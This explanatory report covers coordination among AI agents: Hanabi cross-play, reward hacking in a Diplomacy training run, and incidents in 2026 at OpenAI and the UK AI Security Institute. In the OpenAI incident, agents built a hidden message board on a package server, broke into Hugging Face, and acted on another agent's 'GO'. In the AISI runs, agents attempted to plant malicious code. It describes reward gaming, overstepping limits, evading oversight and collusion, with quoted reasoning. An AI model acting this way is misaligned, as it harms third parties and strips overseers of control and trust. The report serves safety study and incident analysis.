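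Wolski and colleagues tested whether it is enough to pair runs of one program with different seeds, since in practice an agent's partner may come from another team that has written its own version of the same method. They made 22 versions of Other-Play by changing details such as the network type and learning schedule, and kept the 11 that played well. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so the simpler test worked well here, though it may not for other methods or games. They also warn against using too few seeds, because in one version three weak runs out of eight could have distorted the average.

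### When partners never change

A private code may be acceptable in a team that always stays together. Bard and colleagues treat self-play in Hanabi as a challenge in its own right, separate from playing with strangers. People who play together regularly also agree on conventions, and some write guides to them. A company that builds all the robots in a warehouse may not care whether they could work with another company's robots.

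Avoiding conventions can also lower a team's score. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) presents a training method whose simplest version uses no conventions. In three-player Hanabi, agents trained this way scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play, while agents trained with Other-Play scored 23.98 and 17.36. The convention-free agents are better with unfamiliar partners, but a team that never meets one would lose about 3.5 points per game with no benefit.

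The objection is sound for an experiment whose only goal is the best possible fixed team. In that case the private code serves the goal, and the self-play score correctly measures the team's performance. The same code is unintended when researchers expect the agents to work with new partners, or present the score as evidence of general coordination skill. A team meant to stay fixed can also change, because a developer who retrains one agent from scratch creates a new partner for all the others. Even if the team never changes, a private code makes supervision harder, because someone who reads "red" in the game record will naturally think the hint is about colour.

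### Whether newer benchmarks require agents to respond

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined 37 tasks from widely used benchmarks. They trained agents with standard methods and asked, among other things, whether memory improved the score and whether a teammate's past helped to predict an agent's next action. For the second question they measured

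I(past of agent i ; next action of agent j | past of agent j),

averaged over the episode. This is the mutual information between one agent's history and the other's action, beyond what the second agent's own history already predicts. The table gives the number of tasks that met each criterion. SMAX is a simplified version of the StarCraft battles.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Memory improves the score | Teammate's past predicts an agent's action |
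|---|---|---|---|
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| SMAX, maps in the style of SMACv2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

Memory helped in 43% of the 37 tasks, and a teammate's past was informative in 81%. OvercookedV2, which hides information from some of the cooks, did better than the original game on the second measure, as its designers intended. The SMACv2-style maps did no better than the original ones, although three maps are too few for a firm comparison. The memory result for SMAX is also ambiguous, because a network with memory can count time steps and might use the count to follow a script.

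These figures probably overstate how much agents respond to each other. Tessera and colleagues counted a task if any agent under any training method met the criterion. The threshold was the measure's average value after shuffling the agents' actions, and unrelated agents could exceed that average fairly often by chance. Like a message log, the measure also shows only a statistical link, not that one agent responds to another. The low counts are therefore more informative than the high ones, though they too depend on the training method. For instance, the agents trained on Hanabi failed to make good use of memory, but memory may still be useful in Hanabi.

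*Coordination Matters* (2026) recommends reporting both a team's score and how the team works. Its suggested measures include how often agents choose the same task by mistake, how often joint actions succeed, how evenly agents share the work and how many actions they waste. These measures would reveal when one agent does everything, even if the team's score were excellent.

In 2025, reinforcement-learning agents still normally scored well in self-play and poorly in cross-play. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) reported a best self-play score of 24.61 out of 25 in Hanabi, but described play with unfamiliar partners, especially people, as unsolved.

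By November 2026, language models had closed much of this gap with a different method. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to write a game-playing program that would cooperate well with independently developed partners. The model could test its program only by pairing it with a copy of itself, then revise it. The researchers repeated this six times from scratch for each model and paired the resulting programs. The table shows self-play results, then cross-play results, for one OvercookedV2 kitchen and one version of Yokai.

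| Method | OvercookedV2 | Yokai |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 154 / −55 | 7.5 / 1.6 |
| Other-Play | 122 / 4 | 6.6 / 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 134 / 134 | 7.0 / 7.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 138 / 137 | 7.5 / 7.3 |

In this kitchen, ordinary self-play has the best score with its own partner and the worst with a new one. The language models also practised only in self-play, so self-play feedback does not by itself force agents to develop private codes. Unlike the ordinary self-play agents, the models knew they would meet strangers and could choose a strategy that a stranger might also choose.

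Shared habits do not seem to fully explain why six programs by the same model worked well together, because Chirra and colleagues found that programs by different companies' models did too. The models also do not seem to have memorised the kitchens, since GPT-6 Astra could not correctly name any of the six layouts. But programs did not always work well together. In one kitchen where partners have to agree on a signal during the game, programs by Claude Opus 5 scored 209 with copies of themselves and 120 with each other.

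Chirra and colleagues also gave the models a written set of conventions that human Hanabi players use. The resulting programs cooperated better than earlier methods with a bot that follows the same conventions, though they scored below the best reinforcement-learning agents in self-play. These programs still rely on a code, but a new partner, or a person checking the game record, can read it beforehand.

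## Diplomacy: language-model agents that sent duplicate messages for reward

Researchers can record everything that language-model agents write to one another, but a training run produces far more text than anyone can read. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an automatic labelling tool to search the transcripts of agents trained to play the board game Diplomacy. In the run they considered successful, the agent had learned to send duplicate messages, because every message earned a small reward. It had also begun to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned no reward.

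### The game and the training

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in 1901 and compete for 34 supply centres. Each centre lets its owner maintain one army or fleet, and a player wins by controlling 18 centres. Before moving, the players negotiate in public or in private. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. There are no dice, and all units are equally strong, so an attack succeeds only if more units support it than support the defender. Players therefore need allies, but no promise is binding.

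*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets ordinary language models play the game through text. Yan and colleagues used this software to train Qwen3-235B, an openly available model from Alibaba. Good Start Labs' *Diplomacy RL* gives more detail, describing a trained model whose settings match the successful run. The model always played France, which starts with three supply centres, and the other six players were copies of Grok-4-fast that did not learn.

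A game lasted ten phases, with up to 40 turns in each. On each turn the agent could use tools to send messages, write in its diary, submit orders or end the phase. The reward had six parts:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gaining or losing a supply centre | +1 or −1 |
| Each centre above the starting three, in every phase | +0.2 |
| Each message in a movement phase | +0.02 |
| Each message in a retreat or adjustment phase | −0.05 |
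| Each malformed tool call | −0.1 |
| Exceeding the length limit for a game | −0.5 |

The agent played games in groups of 16 that began under identical conditions. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each game's return R with the group's average:

A = R − (average R of the 16 games)

Training makes everything the agent wrote in that game more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. The run had 25 updates of about 128 games each and took 95 hours.

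### Why duplicates paid

A message in a movement phase earned 0.02 whatever it contained, so 50 copies of one sentence earned as much as the initial reward for capturing a centre. Suppose all 16 games in a group end with the same position on the board, but in one of them the agent sends 40 extra copies of a message. That game's return is 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 higher, which raises the group average by 0.05. Its A is therefore +0.75, and each of the other games has an A of −0.05. Training then favours the duplicates even though they achieved nothing on the board. (The team's blog post about the study gives the bonus as 0.2, but the paper and Good Start Labs both give 0.02.)

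The training figures suggest that messages made up a sizeable part of the final reward:

| Update | Average reward | Centres | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 3.93 | 117 |
| 12 | 6.00 | 4.68 | 170 |
| 24 | 7.01 | 4.87 | 221 |

If the centres column gives the count at the end of a game, France gained 1.87 centres on average at update 24, for a reward of 1.87. The bonus for holding these extra centres could have added at most 10 × 0.2 × 1.87 = 3.74 over the ten phases, for a total of 5.61. Messages were the only other source of positive reward, so they must have supplied at least 1.40. That takes 70 messages per game, which is more than one to every opponent in every phase. The estimate would be lower if the column is an average over the whole game, because France could then have finished with more centres.

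Yan and colleagues still counted the run as successful because they judged it by total reward, which included the message bonus. Reward more than tripled, while the number of centres rose by 24%. The agent did get better at taking territory, but the reward curve exaggerated the improvement. Good Start Labs ran no separate evaluation during training and warns that its figures are not a benchmark.

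In *We Trained an AI on a Board Game*, the company's chief executive, Duffy (2026), reported that after training on Diplomacy, Qwen3-235B improved by over 10% on other games and also did better on a customer-support test. A model can make such gains and still hack its reward, because it can learn useful skills and a useless habit in the same run.

### How a sparse autoencoder labels text

When a language model reads text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. A single number in this list rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that converts the list into a much longer one, in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to reconstruct the original. In its basic form, it calculates

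z = max(0, W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂z + b₂,

where x is the list of activations, z is the longer list and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to bring x̂ close to x, with a penalty for large entries in z. Since only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to respond to one recognisable pattern, such as mentions of dogs. These entries are called features. The autoencoder in the Diplomacy study turned 5,376 activations into about 262,000 features.

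Yan and colleagues gave the transcripts to Google's Gemma 3 27B, for which a trained autoencoder already existed, and took the activations from it rather than from the model that played Diplomacy. The method can therefore be used on transcripts from any model, including one whose internal workings are inaccessible.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had tested this approach by hiding ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder's features revealed the combinations. A language model asked to find such patterns sometimes missed them when given the same texts in a different order.

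### From features to a hypothesis

Yan and colleagues searched 900 games from the successful run, 36 from each update:

1. They split each transcript into overlapping chunks of 1,024 tokens, ran them through Gemma and recorded the most active features for each token.
2. They kept only the text that the agent had written and left out its instructions and the tools' replies.
3. For each game, they reduced each feature's activity to one number, such as its sum, and calculated how closely that number followed the training step. A feature with a strong positive correlation was more active in later games.
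4. A language model read passages in which a feature was active, described what they had in common, and rated how useful the feature was for understanding the agent.
5. A language model then grouped similar features into "meta-features" and wrote a hypothesis for each, such as "agents increasingly issue ultimatums".

One of the individual features responded to duplicate messages. This did not surprise the researchers, who knew about the message bonus. But when they examined the behaviour by hand, they found that the agent was also duplicating its diary entries.

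The researchers checked both findings with regular expressions, which are fixed patterns for searching text. This method doesn't depend on Gemma, the autoencoder or a language model's description of a feature. The number of matches tracked the features' activity, and both kinds of duplicate became more common late in training.

### Why the diary entries might have spread

Yan and colleagues conclude that reward hacking can spread to similar actions that earn no reward. Writing a diary entry closely resembles sending a message, since in both cases the agent calls a tool and supplies text. The training method may also have contributed. If a game scored well because of its many messages, training reinforced everything the agent wrote in that game, including the diary entries.

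The agent may instead have become more repetitive in general. Corrupted text also became more common during training, and the researchers had not included the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model. They did not repeat the training without the message bonus. If duplicate diary entries had still appeared, the bonus could not have been the cause. The evidence that duplication spread from messages to diary entries is therefore one training run in which both increased.

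OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a similar, better-documented case, in which a reward for a playful style in the "Nerdy" personality setting also encouraged the company's models to mention goblins and gremlins. These mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without that setting. OpenAI suspects that reusing model outputs as training data helped the habit spread. That could not have happened in the Diplomacy run, which used only reinforcement learning.

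### Other changes during training

When playing as France, the agent increasingly adopted an imperial persona, using royal titles and referring to Napoleon. The features for "empire" and "royal titles" rose sharply at update 13. The agent also divided the map into spheres of influence more often and switched into foreign languages.

The researchers compared the autoencoder with a language model that summarised each game, then each batch of games, and proposed hypotheses from the summaries. The summaries left out most of these changes in wording but showed strategies that developed over a whole game, such as offering peace while planning an attack.

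The team also had a second training run, whose reward stopped improving. The two runs had similar rewards until update 9, but one feature differed between them from update 6 onward. This feature responded to correct use of the tool that ends a phase, which the agent in the failed run never learned to use correctly. The researchers found this difference only afterwards, and among 262,000 features some are bound to differ between any two runs. The explanation is convincing here because an agent that can't end a phase will struggle to play. Counting successful calls to that tool would probably have revealed the problem just as early.

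### Whether the hypotheses helped people

Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses for clarity and helpfulness. They preferred meta-features to individual features and rated the hypotheses from summaries highly too. But a hypothesis can sound helpful without being so, and the researchers then tested whether the hypotheses helped anyone tell early play from late play.

The researchers showed language models two 250-token excerpts, one from the first five training updates and one from the last five, and asked which came later. Giving the models a hypothesis about how the text changed during training significantly improved their answers for 26 of 29 hypotheses from meta-features, nine of 20 from individual features and three of 14 from summaries. The test was easier for meta-features because the researchers chose one excerpt from passages where the feature was highly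 active and the other at random. A model told that royal titles become more common only had to pick the excerpt that contained them. For individual features, however, the average improvement was almost as large when both excerpts were random (7 percentage points, compared with 8).

Thirty-two volunteers then took a similar test. Without a hypothesis, they were right 48% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The table shows some of the best and worst results when volunteers were given a hypothesis.

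| Hypothesis about later games | Source | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| More claims to spheres of influence | Autoencoder | 100% |
| More hostility to Germany | Summaries | 89% |
| More imperial role-play | Autoencoder | 83% |
| More formal non-aggression pacts | Autoencoder | 33% |
| More use of foreign languages | Autoencoder | 20% |
| Fewer problems with tools | Summaries | 0% |

Accuracy was above 48% for seven of the 12 autoencoder hypotheses and one of the six from summaries. The other ten made people less accurate. In the foreign-language test, several pairs of excerpts contained no foreign language, so people given the hint were looking for something that wasn't there.

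The individual percentages are unreliable because the 277 responses were spread across 18 hypotheses, or about 15 each. Yan and colleagues also measured every hypothesis against the same 48% baseline, so some of the low scores may reflect difficult excerpts. Duplicate messages were not among the 18 hypotheses. The evidence for them comes from the keyword counts, so it does not depend on what the volunteers could recognise in a short excerpt.

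In a final test, the researchers added ten hypotheses, with example messages, to the instructions of an untrained Qwen3 model. The model played ten games with each set of instructions, and its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65 with the additions. The researchers report this as significant (p = 0.006), but their test statistic matches 20 games per condition. With ten, the published averages and spreads give a p-value of about 0.05, which is borderline. They also didn't compare the hypotheses with other advice. Duffy and colleagues had already raised a small model's wins from three games in ten to nine in ten by telling it to play more aggressively, so almost any encouragement to attack might have helped.

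### Whether a simple count would have been enough

A simple count would have been enough to catch the duplicate messages. A short program could compare each message with earlier ones in the same game and plot the share of repeats after every update. This would take almost no effort, and the designers had good reason to do it because of the reward rule. Plotting the message bonus separately from the rest of the reward would also have shown that the agent was sending more messages, but not that they were duplicates.

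The count also finds exact duplicates more thoroughly than the autoencoder does. Gemma processed only 1,024 tokens at a time, so it could detect a repeated message only if both copies fell within the same chunk. A program can compare messages however far apart they are in a game.

The autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows what to count, because it compares thousands of patterns across training without needing a list of suspected behaviours. Nobody had an obvious reason to check the diary, which earned no reward. Someone reading a few transcripts might have noticed a repeated entry but could not have known whether repetition was increasing across thousands of games. A language-model classifier can check every transcript, but usually only for behaviour that someone has described to it.

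It also produces many false leads. About 60% of features were positively correlated with training, so a rising feature is weak evidence by itself. The labels can also make features seem more meaningful than they are. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions in which one part kept its random starting values. When researchers used five features at a time to classify text, the partly random versions did only 3% to 8% worse. A feature can therefore be good at finding a kind of text without representing a concept that the model uses.

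This matters little for duplicate messages, which a program can count exactly, but more for a hypothesis such as "Machiavellian self-reflection", where keywords are a poor substitute for reading the passages. The researchers found even the duplicate diary entries only by following up the message feature by hand.

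## OpenAI, 2026: separate training runs that began leaving each other messages

Unlike the Diplomacy agent, the language-model agents that OpenAI was training in spring 2026 had no messaging tool on many of their tasks. Each worked on its own task in its own sandbox, but all of them got software from the same internal service, and in May they began using that service to leave one another notes. Staff saw signs of this three times before an alert on 19 July led them to stop the agents. By then, agents in an evaluation had used their notes to coordinate a break-in at another company.

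Most of the public record comes from OpenAI itself, which published a *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a shorter blog post in August 2026.

### A server that every agent could write to

Many programming tasks need software packages from the internet, which the agents in the sandbox were not supposed to access. OpenAI therefore ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package server, which downloaded packages from the internet and supplied them to the agents. But the agents all used the same login, which let them add files as well as download them.

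The shared login let the agents interact through the server, so their episodes were no longer separate. A file stayed on the server after the agent that wrote it had finished, so a note could reach an agent that started days later.

### From a stray file to a message board

The earliest agent-written file that OpenAI has confirmed on the server dates from 20 April. OpenAI lists it in a table of events but does not describe its contents or say whether another agent read it.

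The next known file was created by accident. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent spent a long time looking for a workaround and tried to make Artifactory fetch the documents. The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

On 12 May, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. OpenAI quotes its chain of thought, in which it considered uploading a note to ask whether anyone had found the file, "but likely no." It wrote the note anyway: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

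On 13 May, other agents exploring the server began to find notes of this kind. They added their own requests, and the notes gradually became a message board. The shared login already let them write to the server, so they could use the board without breaking into anything. By 26 May, partly using information from the board, they had found a flaw in Artifactory that gave them internet access. OpenAI dates the first confirmed two-way exchange on a second Artifactory server to 17 June.

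When OpenAI later searched its training records, it found other cases that began in much the same way. One agent would write a note into a shared system, often as a memory aid or to test the system. Another would find the note, infer that other agents were present, and use the system to collaborate. In a made-up but representative example from OpenAI, an agent puts a message in a web address on a shared index page, giving the answer to question 12 and asking for the answer to question 19.

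The first note in such a sequence need not be an attempt to communicate. It starts a channel when a second agent takes it as evidence that another agent is present. A search for agents trying to contact one another would therefore miss the first step.

### A new board after the rebuild

By 4 July, the agents were so active on Artifactory that the server crashed. OpenAI took it offline, replaced it with a fresh copy and stopped giving new agents the shared login. The replacement erased the notes as a side effect. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

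The incident centred on ExploitGym, an evaluation of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit a particular software weakness. An agent shows success by retrieving a secret string called a flag. On 8 July, agents working on these tasks found that they could still create directories on the rebuilt server and began writing messages in the directory names.

OpenAI dates the first entry on the new board to 16:01 UTC. METR, which investigated the July events with the research organisation Redwood Research, puts the first message on the main board at about 23:00. Both times are probably right, because OpenAI seems to be counting a test directory as the first entry. By METR's account, the agent that started the board had discovered about seven hours before its first message that it could create directories, and had made several as tests. It later concluded that its task was impossible, and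 only then realised that other agents might read the directory names. It used its first message to ask for ideas.

The rebuild cleared the server, but most of the agents on the new board ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI calls it Internal Model 1 and never intended to release it. The rebuild did not change this model, so when the evaluations resumed it still had anything it had learned about finding and using such a channel.

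By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, offered their expertise in exchange for help, and told one another when to wait and when to go ahead. They also interfered with each other's work, and one complained that another had ignored its requests to pause. Some strayed from their original tasks. "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary," one wrote in its chain of thought. Others read the board and refused to join in: "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not."

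Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied some private data. They were looking for solutions to their tasks and for clues about how the grader worked.

### Why unsolvable tasks led agents to the board

Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

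The 198 unsolved tasks were not necessarily impossible. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, so if the estimate is right, OpenAI's models had already found correct flags for at least 70 or so of them in some other way. This could happen because OpenAI's grader checked only whether the flag was correct, not how the agent had obtained it.

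Impossible tasks also distort training. Suppose agents attempt a solvable task 1,000 times, succeeding honestly 500 times and through a shortcut ten times. The shortcut accounts for about 2% of the rewarded attempts. If the task has no honest solution, the same ten shortcuts are the only rewarded attempts, so training reinforces only the shortcut. OpenAI tries to repair broken training tasks, but it says unstable infrastructure and the size of its runs make it hard to find them all.

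In one such task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a locally hosted social media site. The interface had no way to set the time. After a long search, the agent took control of the machine it was working on, changed the time, and received a positive reward.

Persistence also mattered, because an agent that gives up early has little time to find a message board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board when their tasks were harder and when they reasoned more. To measure its models' limits, OpenAI had let some of them reason far more than its public products allow. It had also trained Internal Model 1 to be highly persistent.

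The server let each agent start with what earlier agents had found out. Without it, a persistent agent with an impossible task might still have cheated, but it would have had to start from nothing.

### What staff saw

Staff or monitoring tools picked up signs of the agents' activity four times:

| Date | What staff or tools noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The information did not reach the leaders of the July response |
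| 27 June | Scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | A server outage, then signs of an intruder with administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity involving the server's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |

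The internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May, about two weeks after the first request. OpenAI says that the wider implications were not understood at the time, but it doesn't explain what the team made of the observation or whom it told. One agent writing an odd file is easy to treat as a fault in one episode, and someone would have had to ask who was reading the file to recognise that a group of agents was involved.

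The responders came closest to the right interpretation on 27 June, when they traced an alert about network scanning to a group of agents that were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. On-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run, and the break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. Scanning and attacking computers may have looked normal in a test of hacking ability, so the responders may have thought the agents were just doing their task too energetically.

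The outage on 4 July first looked like a reliability problem, but responders then found an unauthorised user account and altered settings, which are familiar signs of a break-in. They followed normal security practice by closing the route the intruder had used, revoking credentials and informing JFrog. These measures dealt with access to the server but not with the agents' ability to communicate through it. On-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier, but OpenAI says that its incident leaders did not know about it or understand its importance.

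The alert on 19 July was also about credentials. Hugging Face had announced a break-in three days earlier, and OpenAI had already contacted the company as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI linked the alert to the break-in on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged scanning, downtime and misuse of credentials, all possible side effects of coordination, but none of the alerts was about agents exchanging messages. The company had monitors that read chains of thought but did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the blog post that they "should have".

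### What OpenAI found in its training records

After the incident, OpenAI searched the chains of thought, actions and final answers in millions of episodes from past training and evaluation runs. It used language-model monitors that it had since improved to recognise the behaviour seen in July.

For one training run that contributed to Internal Model 1, OpenAI measured how often agents communicated without authorisation. The overall rate stayed roughly constant during training, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. These cases were still rare enough that OpenAI plotted them on an enlarged scale.

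Counting the notes alone would have hidden this change. Suppose ten in every 1,000 agents leave a note for others throughout training. At first, one of the ten notes contains an answer and the rest are harmless tests. Later, five contain answers, so the number of agents sharing answers has risen fivefold while the total is still ten.

Improving the monitors with hindsight probably doesn't explain the rise, because a better monitor should find more cases at every stage of training. A change in how agents write could explain some of it. If later versions of the model stated their plans more explicitly, the monitors would have caught more cases even if the behaviour had stayed the same.

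Notes accumulated on the Artifactory server while the model trained, so later agents had more to read and share, and more evidence that somebody might answer. Serious communication could therefore have become more common even if the model's own tendency to communicate had not changed. OpenAI could separate the effect of the notes from the effect of training by testing early and late versions of the model on the same two copies of the server, one with notes and one without, but it has not reported such a test.

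The same review found that two related behaviours, cheating and probing systems outside the task, became more common during training. This makes it less likely that the communication was an isolated quirk, and fits an explanation based on reward.

### Why the agents helped one another

OpenAI believes that its multi-agent training led to the unauthorised communication. Collaboration is useful on tasks that come with a collaboration tool, so training reinforces it. A model that has only met other agents as teammates may treat any agent it finds as a teammate, even one it finds through a package server. The agents' reactions to the board fit this explanation. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one wrote in its chain of thought. "We've found other agents!"

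But OpenAI states this as a belief and has not published a comparison with a model trained without the collaboration tool. METR and Redwood did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, which their agreement with OpenAI did not cover.

A second explanation is that the agents would use anything that might raise their reward, including each other. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) suspects that things went wrong mainly because the board first appeared during training, when a model is rewarded for success. Unsolved tasks dominated the board, which supports this explanation, as does the request on 12 May. The agent that made it did not expect an answer, but asking took almost no effort and it had no better option.

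Some agents continued for days after obtaining the correct flag because they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, but the agents were still seeking reward, because they thought continuing would improve their score.

Reward-seeking explains why agents asked for help better than it explains why others gave it. An agent that answers an unfamiliar agent's question usually gains nothing directly, though it might expect a favour in return or hope that the group will find a method everyone can use. One agent gave a reason that was still self-interested, though rather speculative. It wrote that helping a peer would not benefit its own task, but that the "collective may yield generic route".

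METR also found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. This has led some observers to suggest that OpenAI's training had taught the model to sacrifice itself for others. Suppose an experiment lowers an agent's own expected reward by c, and raises the expected reward of each of n other agents by g. The agent's own reward changes by −c, but the group's total changes by

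n·g − c.

If c is 0.2, n is 50 and g is 0.01, the agent loses 0.2 while the group gains 0.3. Training should discourage this choice if it rewards each agent only for its own result, but would encourage it if it rewards the group's total. A model trained on the group's total might then keep making the same choice in an evaluation where each agent is scored separately.

This is the least well supported of the three explanations, since OpenAI has not said that it trained the model on shared rewards. Many of the agents that made sacrifices may also have given up very little. According to METR, recruiters on the board looked for agents that had nearly used up their budget. They told one agent, which had already seen a flag it wasn't supposed to have, that there would be "NO scoring value loss". If c is close to zero, an agent needs only a slight inclination to help, or a habit of doing what it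 is told, to make the sacrifice.

There is good evidence of such a habit. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its instructions, and it paused. Another agent, which had no authority to give permission, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued: "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" An agent trained to carry out work delegated by other agents might well respond like this, so OpenAI's collaboration training explains the episode more easily than a learned concern for the group does.

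*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the first stage of the incident. The researchers listed a shared message board in the agents' configuration and did not forbid them to use it. Of 35 agents that lacked a key they needed, 11 posted a request for it. The first request came 62 seconds after the first agent started. All 35 read other agents' posts. Agents can therefore start to coordinate almost at once, without weeks of training alongside a growing board. But these agents were told about the board in their configuration, whereas OpenAI's agents had to discover theirs. The result also cannot distinguish between the explanations if the models had already learned to collaborate in earlier training.

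On the present evidence, reward-seeking best explains why agents looked for a channel, and collaboration training best explains why they trusted the agents they found there. Researchers could test both explanations by training otherwise identical models with and without the collaboration tool, then giving them the same unsolvable tasks and writable server.

### Separate runs at the UK AI Security Institute

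Later in July 2026, agents from another developer also used a channel between runs that were supposed to be separate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated computer networks that agents had to break into. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI ran the agents in virtual machines to isolate them from its other systems, but gave them internet access so that they could download tools.

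Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Assuming each run used one model, this happened in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

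One agent left public messages on the code-sharing website GitHub, offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a summary of the incident, adds that separate agents took over an account after finding its access token in a public post and used a shared repository as a message board. GPT-5.6 Sol also found the token, so the channel connected models from two companies.

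Accounts differ on why the token was public. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent leaked it deliberately for other agents to use. The security company NeuralTrust describes the leak as part of the agent's own technical setup, which would make it more like the stray files at OpenAI. NeuralTrust also reports that some later agents thought they had found a competitor, while others recognised another copy of themselves. One wrote informal rules for everyone using the repository.

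Most of the agents involved ran on an Anthropic model, so OpenAI's training cannot be the whole explanation for this kind of behaviour, though Anthropic's models may have had collaborative training of their own. The tasks were also similar in that, in several runs, a mistake in the instructions made agents believe they could not solve the challenge without going outside the permitted scope. The mistake was only part of the cause, since AISI saw the same kinds of behaviour in some runs with correct instructions.

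AISI discovered the incident on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code it had submitted. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The alert came from the attack on the open-source project and was unrelated to the shared account. AISI found the collaboration when it later reviewed all 122 runs, using automated screening followed by manual analysis. Chaos Labs puts the total at 212,840 messages, or about 1,745 per run.

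The agents met on a public website that every run could reach, and AISI found no attempt to break out of the virtual machines, so inspecting the machines would not have revealed the problem. Willison was most surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access at all. AISI says it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved.

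*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, November 2026) used simulations to examine the attack on the open-source project. Mythos 5 often continued the attack in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The investigation focused on that attack, so it does not explain why agents in separate runs worked together.

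The shared account also makes AISI's figures harder to interpret. A rate calculated from 122 runs is most informative when the runs are independent, but here some agents could pick up accounts and instructions that others left behind. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity. The 21% figure for Mythos 5 is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model would act this way if each copy worked alone.

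## How investigators reconstructed the agents' activity afterwards

OpenAI's staff had seen only pieces of the agents' activity, such as an odd file, a network scan and a crashed server. To find out how these fitted together, the company let three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, study its records of the July evaluations. The three published their findings on 26 August 2026, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. METR reports that roughly 1,200 agents posted the message board's 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

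Investigators could not have produced these counts from public information alone. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan had warned a year earlier, in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), that incident reports rely largely on public data, which leaves out useful but sensitive records such as an agent's chain of thought.

### Questions, time and cost

The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the ExploitGym evaluation contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI requested the last question.

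The team spent six days at OpenAI's offices and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens of ordinary English, and 65,000 hours to read 1,300 transcripts of that length, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading.

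### What each visit added

OpenAI originally planned a single visit of two days, then invited the team back twice.

| Visit | Material | What it added |
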